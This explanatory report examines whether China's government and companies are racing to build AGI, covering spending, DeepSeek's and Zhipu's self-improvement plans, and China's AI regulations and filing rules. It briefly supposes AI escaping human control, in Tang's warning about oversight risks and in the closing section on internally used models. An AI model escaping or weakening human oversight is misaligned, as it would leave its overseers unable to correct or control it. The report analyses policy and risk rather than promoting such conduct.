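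### What careful reading cannot reveal

Officials are sometimes vague on purpose. When reporters asked in September 2026 about President Trump's decision to call AI "super intelligence", China's Foreign Ministry replied that it "attaches importance" to the new term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The reply avoided a quarrel, but it is not evidence that Beijing expects or fears superintelligence. An analyst could easily read more into it than its drafters intended.

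The secrecy of Chinese policy-making has long been a problem for foreign observers, who see only the compromise when ministries disagree. Victor, a former senior China analyst at the US Defense Department, notes in *China's Thickening Information Fog* (2024) that American intelligence has considered the country a "hard target" since 1949.

Censorship makes silence especially hard to interpret. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Irene Zhang, 2026) translates part of a September 2026 blog post by the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu about life alongside superhuman AI. Liu began to describe a future in which AI brings about communism, then stopped and told his readers that he feared the censors would block the post. Most authors do not explain what they leave out, so when a Chinese text does not mention catastrophe, a foreign reader often cannot tell whether its author is unworried or just careful.

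## Whether China is racing to build AGI

Much of the quarrel over whether China is racing comes from a loose use of the word. An AI race is a contest in which each side tries to reach a given capability first and changes its behaviour because of the other. For AGI, that gives three tests:

1. Does the actor aim to reach AGI before its rival? Wanting better AI is not enough, and neither is hoping for AGI some day.
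2. Has it committed money, chips and people on a scale that fits the aim?
3. Does it act differently because of the rival, for example by hurrying, keeping its methods secret or giving up other goals?

Whether China is racing to build AGI needs to be answered separately for the central government and the companies, because founders' ambitions are not government policy and may differ from it.

### Why many specialists think Beijing is not racing

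Their main evidence is AI Plus, the policy of spreading AI through industry, science and public services. The State Council set it out in detail in August 2025, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Sheehan told Thompson that Xi expects AI to help a huge number of industries, and that AI is now "far and away" the technology China's leaders care about most. Specialists on this side therefore think Beijing takes AI seriously, but as a way to make factories and laboratories more productive rather than to reach AGI first.

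In a September 2025 essay for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers considered current methods a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and it was unclear whether they wanted it. After DeepSeek and Zhipu released strong models in 2024, the government pushed harder for adoption, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-type project. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) still described Chinese officials as intent on domestic uses of AI that they can monitor and steer.

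Kyle Chan's *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings) argues that Chinese developers are competing over efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products such as cars, phones and robots. Some specialists also call this competition a race. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), for example, introduced AI Plus as Beijing's "latest strategy for winning the AI race". That phrase refers to this competition, so it is not evidence of a race to AGI.

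The lack of a known AGI project doesn't rule one out, because the original Manhattan Project was secret, but spending on the necessary scale would be harder to hide. In early 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk staged a debate between a Believer, who thought China was racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. ChinaTalk judged the Skeptic's case stronger, especially about the government. The table combines figures from that debate with Chan's more recent total for the American companies.

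| Spender | What the money covers | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of China | Finance for the whole AI industry, $140 billion over five years from 2025 | $28 billion |
| Alibaba | Cloud and AI hardware, $52.4 billion over three years from 2025 | $17.5 billion |
| Google | Spending in 2024 | $52.6 billion |
| Microsoft | Spending in 2024 | $75.6 billion |
| Amazon | Spending in 2024 | $77.8 billion |
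| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together | Announced AI spending for 2026 | $650 billion |

The American total for 2026 averages about $162 billion per company, roughly nine times what Alibaba planned to spend in an average year. The Bank of China's programme is large, but it includes loans and insurance as well as investment, and it also covers robotics, new materials and biomanufacturing. State programmes closer to AGI were much smaller. An earlier national AI "megaproject" spent only $300 million across dozens of small research projects. The industry ministry listed AGI as a focus of one funding round, which also covered the metaverse, but it wanted data centres with just 1,024 GPUs, the chips used for training AI.

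The Believer objected that low spending does not prove a lack of interest, because American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy. The Skeptic replied that China added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them among small data centres that often stood partly idle. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China described a similar problem a year later in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments on the new Five-Year Plan. She wrote that local officials had built data centres to meet regional targets, often with little regard for demand, and that the plan was trying to stop them. A government that thought AGI was close would probably have concentrated those chips much sooner.

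Brookings reports that after the United States relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry. That choice makes more sense if Beijing expects AI to matter for decades than if it thinks the contest will be over in two or three years. Beijing has also let its companies give away their best models. Laboratory leaders who spoke at the World AI Conference in July reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), although there were public reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced ones.

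On the third test, the government has changed its conduct because of the United States. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society told DigiChina that the previous Five-Year Plan predated Washington's sweeping chip controls, and that the new one puts far more weight on controlling critical technologies at home. But a country cut off from foreign chips would want to make its own even if its leaders thought AGI was impossible.

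### The argument that Beijing is pursuing AGI

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese science at Georgetown's CSET, think the focus on AI Plus has led foreigners to miss half of China's AI policy. CSET made this argument in a reply to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and the retired general Jack Shanahan, who had praised China for applying AI while Americans chased AGI. CSET agreed that China was ahead in spreading AI through society, but said it had "by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". According to CSET, the Chinese government backs several routes to AGI at once, including large language models, AI modelled on the brain, hybrids that use brain-computer interfaces, and embodied AI, which learns through robots or other machines that interact with their surroundings.

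*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined Chinese doubts that language models are the way to general AI. If state institutes share those doubts, a resource test that counts GPUs will underestimate their effort. CSET's study of Wuhan found that China's top state-funded AI institutes were working on embodied alternatives. Hannas and Chang also told Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat that their team had read thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the Chinese and English terms for AGI used interchangeably. They concluded that both countries were "talking the same endgame".

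In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, written for the Washington think tank Jamestown Foundation, Johnson (2025) goes further and calls AGI a top-priority project of the Party's technology planners. His account begins with the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which mentions "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose founder, Song-Chun Zhu, had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. In 2023 the city issued measures calling for "exploring new paths toward AGI", including embodied and brain-inspired ones. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and Shanghai announced an AGI programme in April 2025. That same month Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top leaders, to "seize the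 decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI.

Johnson's best point is that China divides such work between the state and companies. Under what the Party calls the "new national system", the state builds computing centres, pays for research and competitions, and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn the results into products on a large scale. A search for a Chinese Manhattan Project would therefore fail even if China were serious about AGI, because the work would not be in one place.

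His evidence is good for cities and institutes but weaker for the central government. He writes that Xi's 2018 speech on AI presupposed an ambition to build AGI, but admits that Xi did not use the term. He treats a June 2025 industry ministry meeting on "general large models" as being about AGI, although the Five-Year Plan later distinguished between the two. The passages he quotes from the AI Plus document concern scientific models, AI agents and new kinds of company. He also cites a remark by Alibaba's chief executive as a sign of what the "Party-state" thinks. He gives no budget for the Beijing institute, so a reader cannot tell whether it resembles a national programme or a large university department.

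The 2017 plan set the goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. But that goal covers the whole field, and China could reach it without AGI by leading in robots and medical software. Hannas, Chang and Johnson make a reasonable case that parts of the Chinese state want AGI and pay for research on it. They offer much less evidence that the central government is trying to build AGI before the United States, or that it has changed its AGI research because of American progress.

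### What the 2026 Five-Year Plan changed

The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 called for exploring AGI, which gave Johnson's view some support. Writing for DigiChina, Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the 2021 plan. He also noted its combative language about winning "the strategic initiative" amid "fierce international competition", and he thought it had much in common with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

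Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, pointed out in the same collection that the government's annual work report, released at the same time as the five-year plan, does not mention AGI. She inferred that officials consider AGI a longer-term goal, worth including in a five-year plan but not urgent enough for a one-year plan. Qian adds that AGI is also missing from the five-year plan's executive summary, and calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" ("AGI-pilled" means believing that AGI is coming soon and acting on that belief). Johnson had predicted more prescriptive targets for computing and model capabilities. The plan covers computing extensively, including a proposal to explore "ultra-large" clusters, but sets no target for AGI.

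The subsidies around the plan also favour other goals. Charles Sun of Yale, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, describes a proposed 20 per cent price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and energy subsidies that have reportedly halved power costs for some data centres with Chinese chips. In his view, the state makes cooperation with its goals the cheapest option for companies rather than ordering them to build particular models. These measures most directly reward independence from American hardware.

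Chinese academics are often much blunter about competition with America. *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’* (Zhou, 2026) reports that one of them called the AI race a "knockout game" that China must not lose, and warned that falling behind could even weaken Beijing's position on Taiwan. The academic was urging China to reform how it innovates, and would have had less reason to write such a warning if they thought the government was already racing hard.

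### What the companies want

Chinese developers are far more open about wanting AGI. ChinaTalk's Believer quoted several of them in early 2025. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years", and Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (also known abroad as Z.ai), spoke of an "aim to lead the world". But Robin Li of Baidu thought that even the best AI was far from AGI. According to Qian, Ren Zhengfei of Huawei contrasts China's practical uses of AI with an American pursuit of AGI that he sees as more philosophical.

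Early in 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), said that the company's ultimate goal was AGI. By September he was calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, as Johnson reports. Wu's reasons for wanting AGI were commercial. He had said that wages make up half of the world's economic output, so a machine that could do most human work would create the largest industry on earth. A company could want that market just as much without any American competitors in AI.

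Such statements are easy to make, and founders make them partly to attract money. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, described his route to AGI shortly before the company first sold shares to the public. Liang was also addressing investors, in a four-hour meeting in May 2026, but he reportedly told them that AGI research would come before profit, an unusual pitch. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported this at the time. In July an apparent transcript leaked. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* translates many of his answers and warns that he has not confirmed them. But The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* relayed a report on the transcript by Yicai, a state-owned news outlet. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports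 that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round days after the comments went viral. None of this proves that the wording is accurate, though DeepSeek could easily have disowned a forged transcript.

In the transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek now builds models primarily to help its own researchers, because a model that speeds up work on its successor is the fastest route to AGI. He says the main obstacle is that today's models cannot keep learning after training, and that nobody has found a way to make this work. He expects AGI to arrive without any "critical point", though progress may speed up as AI does more of the research.

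DeepSeek aims to build AGI, and its founder cares about speed but seems less concerned about being first. *The DeepSeek Thesis*, ChinaTalk's analysis of the leaked minutes, finds that he assumes America will keep its lead in capability for now while China drives down the price. DeepSeek's researchers rarely work overtime and can spend at least half their time on projects they choose. The company also publishes its models, so its competitors soon share any advantage it gains. These practices would be odd for a company that believed the first to reach AGI would dominate the rest.

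DeepSeek's resources are substantial for a start-up but small compared with those of the American giants. It raised 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) in May, and Liang put in 40 per cent. Huawei allotted it 16,000 of its newest AI chips. The state's role is unclear. TMTPost reported that the government-backed semiconductor fund would be among the lead investors, but Liang told the meeting, "the government won't give me a single cent". ChinaTalk suspects that he wanted to reassure investors about financial discipline and advises against taking the remark literally.

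### Company plans for self-improving AI

In 2026 Chinese developers also began to speak openly about recursive self-improvement. *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that in March Luo Fuli, who leads AI development at the electronics company Xiaomi, told officials and investors at a state-backed forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend of the coming year. According to jacquesthibs, by November Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

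Zhipu has gone furthest in describing what it intends to do. In July Tang announced a plan for AGI research called "Touch High", which he outlined in an internal letter described in TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). In September the company raised about HK$39.3 billion, and its stock exchange filing described a "fully self-training" system in which each generation of its GLM models builds the training environments for the next. The financial news site 华尔街见闻's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0* ("Zhipu gives an early look at GLM-6.0") sets out the three parts:

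- Models generate and check much of their own training data, with human spot checks.
- AI agents turn real tasks into exercises, attempt them and write the programs that check the answers.
- Models improve the software on which they themselves run.

The third part already exists in a small way. On 17 September Tang announced that GLM-5.3-Flash had helped to tune the system that serves it to users, roughly tripling the system's capacity in two weeks. In one case an AI agent traced a delay through code in two programming languages to a process that was failing to release a lock. The repair cut the time lost on data transfers from more than 30 per cent to less than 1 per cent. 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) ("Tang Jie writes that Zhipu has achieved the smallest loop of RSI") quotes him as saying that the company is still far from recursive self-improvement. People set the goals, build the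 tests and review every risky change. The work made the model cheaper to run, which frees chips for research, but did not make it more intelligent.

Zhipu has allocated 60 per cent of its new funding, about HK$23.5 billion (US$3 billion), to recursive self-improvement, ordinary model development, chips and serving customers, and has until June 2028 to spend it. Chinese reports that the full 60 per cent is going into recursive self-improvement are therefore misleading. The four big American companies would spend the same amount in less than two days at the rate they have announced for 2026.

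The Skeptic's 2025 claim that nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips needs correcting. By August 2026, Zhipu (2026) had reported a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips in its half-year results. The company uses it to answer customers' requests rather than to train new models, but it shows that a Chinese start-up can now assemble a cluster of that size.

It is hard to say whether companies pass the third test, because fear of a competitor in Beijing or Hangzhou could explain much of their hurry. Liang complained to his investors that China had far too many developers, all doing the same thing. He expected some to give up once they found the business less profitable than they had hoped, leaving three or four in real competition. American influence is easier to see in the companies' choice of research. In *The Road to AGI May Have Been Wrong From the Start*, Wang Peng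 of the Tencent Research Institute complains that once storytellers have fixed the direction, everyone else can only compete to run faster along the same road.

### Gradual AGI through robots, or sudden AGI through software

Qian contrasts the gradual, robotic AGI that many Chinese scientists expect with a sudden advance through software. How much it matters to be first depends on which of these happens. In the software case, AI improves itself entirely inside data centres. Once an AI is good enough at AI research, its owner can run thousands of copies at once, so progress might become very sudden and a small lead could be decisive.

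In the embodied version, the loop includes acting in the physical world. Zhang Peng of Zhipu, whom Qian quotes, would start with a "brain" that understands language and images, then add hands, feet and a world model, which predicts how the surroundings will respond to an action. The system would act, compare the result with its prediction, and learn from the difference. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Bo, who pioneered this research in China in the 1980s, both think embodiment matters for reaching general intelligence. Each round of learning requires a robot, and building another robot costs more than copying a file. Progress therefore depends on how many robots a country can build and put to work, which makes a sudden leap much less likely.

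Qian suspects that this theory is popular partly because of China's circumstances. China has few advanced chips and many robot factories, so its scientists have good reason to prefer a route that relies more on factories. American laboratories have more advanced chips and fewer robot factories, and they favor a route that relies more on chips.

The embodied theory also weakens the main argument that China is not pursuing AGI. If robots learn general intelligence by working in factories, then a policy of putting AI into factories is also AGI research, and AI Plus is not evidence that Beijing is interested in something else. CSET makes this point, saying that Chinese scientists see no contradiction between practical AI and AGI. But if every warehouse robot counts as a step towards AGI, no industrial policy could count as evidence against a Chinese AGI programme. Qian thinks the state probably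 backs robots because of the low birth rate and shrinking workforce, and that scientists at state-backed laboratories present their AGI research as AI Plus to get support.

The evidence since Qian's essay suggests that the division exists within China as much as between China and America. Liang told investors that embodiment may be the endpoint for DeepSeek, but he considers world models "irrelevant" to the search for higher intelligence and expects self-improving software to solve robotics later. Zhipu's plan is also mostly about software. Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang now calls recursive self-improvement a critical pathway to AGI and warns that it creates new risks for human oversight. Americans who are reassured by the belief that China is working on slow, robotic AGI may therefore be right about only some Chinese companies.

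### Which specialists have changed their view

Opinion has changed mostly about the companies. Thompson partly links the Liang transcript to growing doubts among those who denied that China was AGI-pilled. Qian argued for revising that view earlier, in spring 2026. In February, Chan wrote in *Does China care about AGI?* that Chinese technology leaders and researchers talked openly about AGI while policymakers did not seem focused on a race to it. His Brookings commentary treated Liang and Wu as exceptions among Chinese developers, a view that is harder to maintain given what Zhipu, Xiaomi and Tencent have said since.

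Chorzempa's emphasis has also changed. In March he compared the two governments' plans and described the usual picture of Chinese companies as fast followers that concentrate on spreading open models. In September he put more weight on their ambitions for AGI and recursive self-improvement in his remarks to Thompson, citing Moonshot's stated goals and other companies' earnings calls. He still called them fast followers, but that term implies that they want to arrive soon after the leader.

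jacquesthibs suggests that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. That may be true of most of them, but Alibaba's chief executive had named superintelligence as the goal more than a year earlier.

Specialists have revised their views of the central government much less. Brookings' June podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) still treated the race as an oversimplification of the two countries' different goals. Sheehan still says that China's leaders have not accepted the Silicon Valley story about AGI. Qian is more worried. In introducing her translation of Wang's essay, she agrees that there was never a single AI race but writes, "I fear that the story has already become a reality."

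In 2025 ChinaTalk said its verdict could change if the government or major investors started "radically centralizing resources" and also changed their tone in public. The tone has changed, especially among companies. Among possible signs of centralization, the proposal for ultra-large computing clusters deserves the closest attention, because a few very large sites reserved for training frontier models would be much harder to explain as industrial policy than thousands of factory robots.

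## What China's AI regulation shows about state priorities

China has had binding rules on AI since 2022. These rules can be better evidence of the government's priorities than its plans are, because companies spend money to comply and enforcement may slow growth.

Economists call an action a costly signal if someone insincere would be unlikely to take it. A ministry loses nothing by praising responsible AI. But if it takes a popular app off the market, the company loses customers and the government loses some of the growth it wants, so a government that didn't care about the app's harms would probably leave it alone. A rule is much weaker evidence of the government's priorities if nobody enforces it or if companies were already doing what it requires. Even a costly rule does not always show which aim officials had, because the same rule can serve several.

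### The five main rules

The earliest rule, in force since March 2022, covers algorithms that recommend content or products, though it never uses the term "artificial intelligence". According to *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024), companies must "actively transmit positive energy" and have staff adjust lists of top searches to suit official values. Users can switch recommendations off, delete the tags that an app uses to profile them, and ask for an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their rights. The rule also forbids unreasonable price discrimination and protects the pay and rest of workers whose schedules an algorithm sets.

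A rule on synthetic media, which Chinese regulators call "deep synthesis", took effect in January 2023. Companies must check users' real names, review their requests and the software's output, and remind anyone who edits a person's face or voice to get that person's consent. All output needs a digital watermark, and output that might mislead the public also needs a visible label. Officials signed the rule five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) reports that officials soon decided a rule designed for deepfakes was inadequate for chatbots.

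The Interim Measures on generative AI came into force in August 2023. Companies that offer chatbots or image generators to the public must use lawful training data, respect privacy and intellectual property, and uphold "core socialist values". Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment and a filing with the regulator.

Since September 2025, a separate rule has required two labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that people can see one label and software can read the other in the file's metadata.

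The latest rule, in force since 15 July 2026, covers companion chatbots, which imitate a human personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains the rule article by article. Companies may not offer virtual partners or family members to anyone under 18, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other companion services. A chatbot must not encourage self-harm, foster dependence or keep talking to stop a user from leaving. After every two hours of continuous use, it must remind users how long they have been on. If a user seems suicidal, the company must step in and alert a guardian or emergency contact.

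### What companies file and what happens if they fail

Companies may have to make two kinds of filing, which the law firm Haldanes calls a dual-track system. The older one covers algorithms with "public opinion properties". A company that runs such an algorithm must tell the CAC how it trained and uses it, including which datasets it used, and must submit a security self-assessment. Under the 2022 rule, it must file within ten business days of starting the service. The CAC then publishes a short version of the filing.

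Some companies have had to make more than five filings for a single app because each algorithm needs its own. In early meetings, CAC officials reportedly understood so little of the technical detail that company representatives had to explain it with metaphors. Sheehan thinks these meetings were still useful because regulators learned what they did not know and could use the registry for later rules.

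The newer filing is for generative models, and it comes before launch. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the process as registration plus a security assessment that the company has to pass. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out the detailed requirements. Under an earlier version, which the standards committee TC260 issued in February 2024, the company had to put at least 1,000 questions to the model from a bank covering 31 risks, and at least 90 per cent of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse. It could refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample that it ought to answer, so a company could not pass by building a chatbot that avoided every sensitive subject.

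A company that fails mainly faces delay, because it cannot lawfully offer its product until it passes. After launch, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections or suspend the service. Under the companion rule, app stores must also refuse or remove any app that lacks the required assessment. Companies must repeat that assessment when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, and provincial CAC offices review the reports once a year. Fines range from 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and the upper limit applies even if someone is harmed. A suspension would hurt a large company far more than a fine that small.

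The procedure has not kept the market small. Within three weeks of the 2023 measures taking effect, eleven companies had reportedly received approval. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian examined more than 6,000 records of generative AI models that companies had filed by November 2025 and described the result as a free-for-all.

### What changed between the draft and the final text in 2023

The CAC published a draft of the generative AI measures in April 2023, and the final text came out in July. The changes between the two show which controls officials were willing to give up after companies and other ministries objected. The table draws mainly on *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, by Sun and Zeng.

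| Subject | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Services for "the public", without a definition | Excludes companies, universities and others that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China |
| Training data | Companies must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies must take "effective measures" to improve it |
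| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Companies must work to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Illegal output | Companies must stop the model from producing it again within three months | Companies must stop it, remove it and report it to the CAC |
| Profiling users from what they type | Forbidden | No ban |
| Filing and security assessment | For providers generally | Only for services that could sway opinion or mobilise people |
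| Inspections | Companies describe their data and algorithms | Companies hand over the data and algorithms themselves |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan, and suspension or termination of the service | Suspension, with no fines of its own |
| Foreign services | No blocking power | The CAC can have them blocked |
| Users | No duties regarding content | Must also uphold core socialist values |
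| Help for the industry | Little | Three articles that promote innovation, shared data and Chinese chips |

Officials made their largest concessions on requirements that no developer could have met, such as guaranteeing the truth of text from millions of websites or building a chatbot that never makes a mistake. They also gave up control over research and over AI that a company uses only internally. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) lists this narrower scope first among the main changes. But officials kept political control of what the public reads. They extended responsibility for it to users, gained a power to block foreign chatbots and strengthened inspections. Dropping the fines was a small concession, since the maximum was about $14,000.

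Sun and Zeng attribute several changes to the draft to comments from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from research institutes tied to the industry ministry. The CAC approved the final version internally on 23 May, only 13 days after the consultation closed, so officials may have known the main objections beforehand. The added signatories probably mattered too. The CAC issued the draft alone, but six other bodies co-signed the final text, including the state planning commission and the science ministry, which have more interest in promoting AI than in policing speech.

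Something similar happened with the rule on AI companions. In ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, Jeffrey Ding translated a commentary by Chen He, a compliance manager at a Chinese securities firm, on the December 2025 draft. At the time, companies could train models on users' conversations by default as long as users could reach the opt-out within four clicks. The draft would have required each user's separate consent. Chen expected companies to object together, and Ding predicted that regulators would also soften a clause requiring training data to reflect core socialist values.

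Ding correctly predicted that the final version would be looser, but was only partly right about which provisions would change. The final version requires separate consent only for sensitive personal information, so companies can still learn from most conversations. Its definition is also narrower than the official draft's, which covered emotional interaction in general and did not exempt work assistants or customer service. The final version keeps the clause on socialist values in training data. As in 2023, companies gained more freedom to build and sell products, while the Party kept its authority over content.

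### How the rules get written

Sheehan describes China's AI policymaking as a "policy funnel" with four layers, and disagrees with the many foreigners who assume that Xi Jinping decides the rules. The process starts with an event or a new technology that causes trouble. Officials interpret the trouble through Xi's priorities and Party ideology, which also rule out some solutions. Scholars, journalists, companies and think tanks then argue about what to do, and finally ministries turn some of their ideas into law. Proposals often move back and forth between these layers.

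The rule on recommendation algorithms began with Toutiao, a news app from ByteDance, which later created TikTok. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that the app did not need an editor-in-chief and should not push values on its users. People's Daily replied within weeks that algorithms made editors-in-chief even more necessary. The CAC's Beijing office summoned Toutiao's managers a year later, and in April 2018 the CAC made app stores block downloads of the app for three weeks. Before Toutiao, the Party could hold a person responsible for putting a story on the front page, but Toutiao let software make that decision.

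The clause on workers had a different source, a September 2020 article in the magazine Renwu. It described how delivery algorithms set deadlines so short that riders ran red lights, sometimes with fatal results. The article drew on years of fieldwork by Chinese sociologists and caused a public outcry. Less than a year later, the CAC included protection for such workers in its draft. People who advised on that draft told Sheehan that the article was the reason, which is unusually direct evidence of a clause's origin.

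Companies also influence China's AI rules. In 2020 Tencent's research institute called "deepfake" an unfair name for AI-generated media and proposed "deep synthesis". The CAC adopted the term, though Sheehan could not establish how it reached the drafters. Its adoption may have hurt Tencent somewhat, because the broader term came with a broader rule that covered ordinary text and image generation as well as face-swapping.

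One bureau of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) drafts each regulation, sometimes after consulting more than a hundred experts. The draft goes to the CAC's other bureaus, then to other ministries, then to the public, and then back to the ministries. Each ministry that signs may add something it wants. For instance, the ban on using algorithms for unfair competition appeared only after the market regulator joined.

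Sheehan's evidence is strongest for the rules of 2022 and 2023. In 2023 he noted that Xi had not taken personal control of AI regulation as he had of Covid policy. Xi has since chaired a Politburo session on AI and spoken at the World AI Conference, so the leadership may now be more closely involved.

### The missing general law and uneven enforcement

In June 2023 China's cabinet announced that it would prepare a general AI law. Sheehan thought a draft might appear in late 2023 or 2024. Scholars soon wrote their own drafts. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, CSET's translation of a draft by Zhang and Yang, sets out who would be liable for misuse of AI and would let developers train on copyrighted material in most cases. But the state had still not passed such a law by autumn 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

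The delay in passing a general AI law may simply mean that regulators prefer narrow rules, which they can write quickly and replace when they fail. Xie, Ren and Zhou, three lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, judged in April 2026 that the regulatory system had already largely taken shape without such a law. But its absence leaves a gap, because the 2023 measures exempt research that a broader statute could have covered. A model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, for example, was not limited to services for the public.

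Nobody seems to publish penalties broken down by rule, so comparisons of enforcement have to rely on individual cases. Regulators act quickly on content. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that they took down nearly a million pieces of AI-generated material in three months.

Protections for delivery workers have been less effective. An engineering manager at one delivery platform told Sheehan that changing the algorithm became a top priority, and Meituan reported that its software now calculates four delivery times and uses the longest. But the rule sets no figure for fair pay or adequate rest, and Sheehan heard that working conditions were still gruelling. The state was willing to make companies treat workers better, but it did not let workers organise to demand better treatment. Police detained leaders of delivery workers' strikes, and they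 arrested a prominent labour organiser soon after a driver set himself on fire over unpaid wages in January 2021.

Some companies have even refused direct requests. Ding cites reports that Alibaba and Tencent would not give customers' loan data to a national credit-scoring scheme.

### Whether the rules are only about censorship

Much of the evidence supports the view that Chinese AI regulation is a form of censorship. An analysis in Lawfare ranks China last among the major AI powers for policies that protect free expression, and notes that the country's main rule on generative AI requires companies to uphold core socialist values. Sheehan, who takes the social aims of the rules seriously, still calls control of information their overriding goal. Regulators also conceded less on this demand than on any other when they revised the drafts.

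Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, accepts most of this but thinks it leaves out too much. Her November 2026 article for the Financial Times appeared in Arabic in Al Bayan under a headline meaning "What the West has not understood about AI safety in China". In it, Sacks writes that she often hears Western commentators contrast Americans who want to protect humanity with a China that wants only to protect the Communist Party. She says they use the contrast as an excuse to oppose new safeguards in the United States. She agrees that the main purpose of the state's review of models is to check that they meet censorship requirements, but she gives several examples that censorship cannot explain:

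- Many technology companies told her in summer 2026 that they were worried about complying with the companion rule. Some had removed their AI agents from app stores altogether.
- Chinese courts have ruled for people who sued after losing their jobs to AI.
- In September the Supreme People's Court ruled that producers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for injury or damage to property, in cases ranging from self-driving cars to price discrimination.
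- Academics with government ties have proposed that AI companies should have to prove they were not responsible for a harm, instead of leaving victims to prove that they were.

She also cites a report on frontier AI risks, including catastrophic loss of control, from a body linked to the CAC. The report is weaker evidence because it is not a binding rule.

The best reply is that the Party may be protecting itself in all these cases. Sacks herself writes that it has to respond to some public demands to keep power. When taxi drivers in Wuhan protested against Baidu's driverless cars, for example, the leadership took notice. On this view, censoring a chatbot and banning virtual girlfriends for teenagers are both meant to prevent unrest. The rules also restrain companies much more than they restrain the state. Lawfare reports that the authorities deleted posts by Lao Dongyan, a law professor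 at Tsinghua University, and suspended her account after she warned that surveillance and a planned national online identity system would expand the state's control over citizens. The open debate that Sheehan and Sacks describe does not always extend to criticism of the state's own use of AI.

That reply explains the Party's motives well, but it gives less support to the claim that the rules are only censorship, because a government that bans manipulative chatbots out of fear for its own position has still banned them. Officials also showed commitment to the companion rule by accepting damage to an industry they were promoting. In August 2025 the government's AI Plus policy called for faster development of companion apps, as Dong and Wang (2026) note in a Chinese law article, and eleven months later the rule came into force and led some companies to withdraw theirs. Some of the rule is about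 political content, but its limits on screen time and its duty to help suicidal users have little to do with politics. Those provisions are good evidence that Chinese regulators care about some social harms, or at least about the public anger that follows them.

### Whether China can restrain its AI companies

The Toutiao and companion app cases show that the state can remove a product from the market when it wants to, so Chinese companies do face some limits. The revisions of 2023 and 2026 also show how much the state will concede when companies object early and the issue is commercial.

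The implications for more dangerous AI are less clear. Regulators can easily see a public app, and app stores and network operators can cut it off, but a training run happens inside a data centre, with no public incident to draw attention to it. The state also has great power over data centres, but none of the five rules shows it using that power to limit how capable a model becomes, which an agreement to slow AI development would require.

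### Why the rules say little about catastrophic risk

An AI model can be dangerous without being released, because it could escape human control or speed up research on its successor inside the company that built it. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) describes the 2023 measures as covering public services but not internal research and use. If DeepSeek builds models mainly to help its own researchers, as the leaked transcript suggests, it could use them this way without the security assessment required before a public launch.

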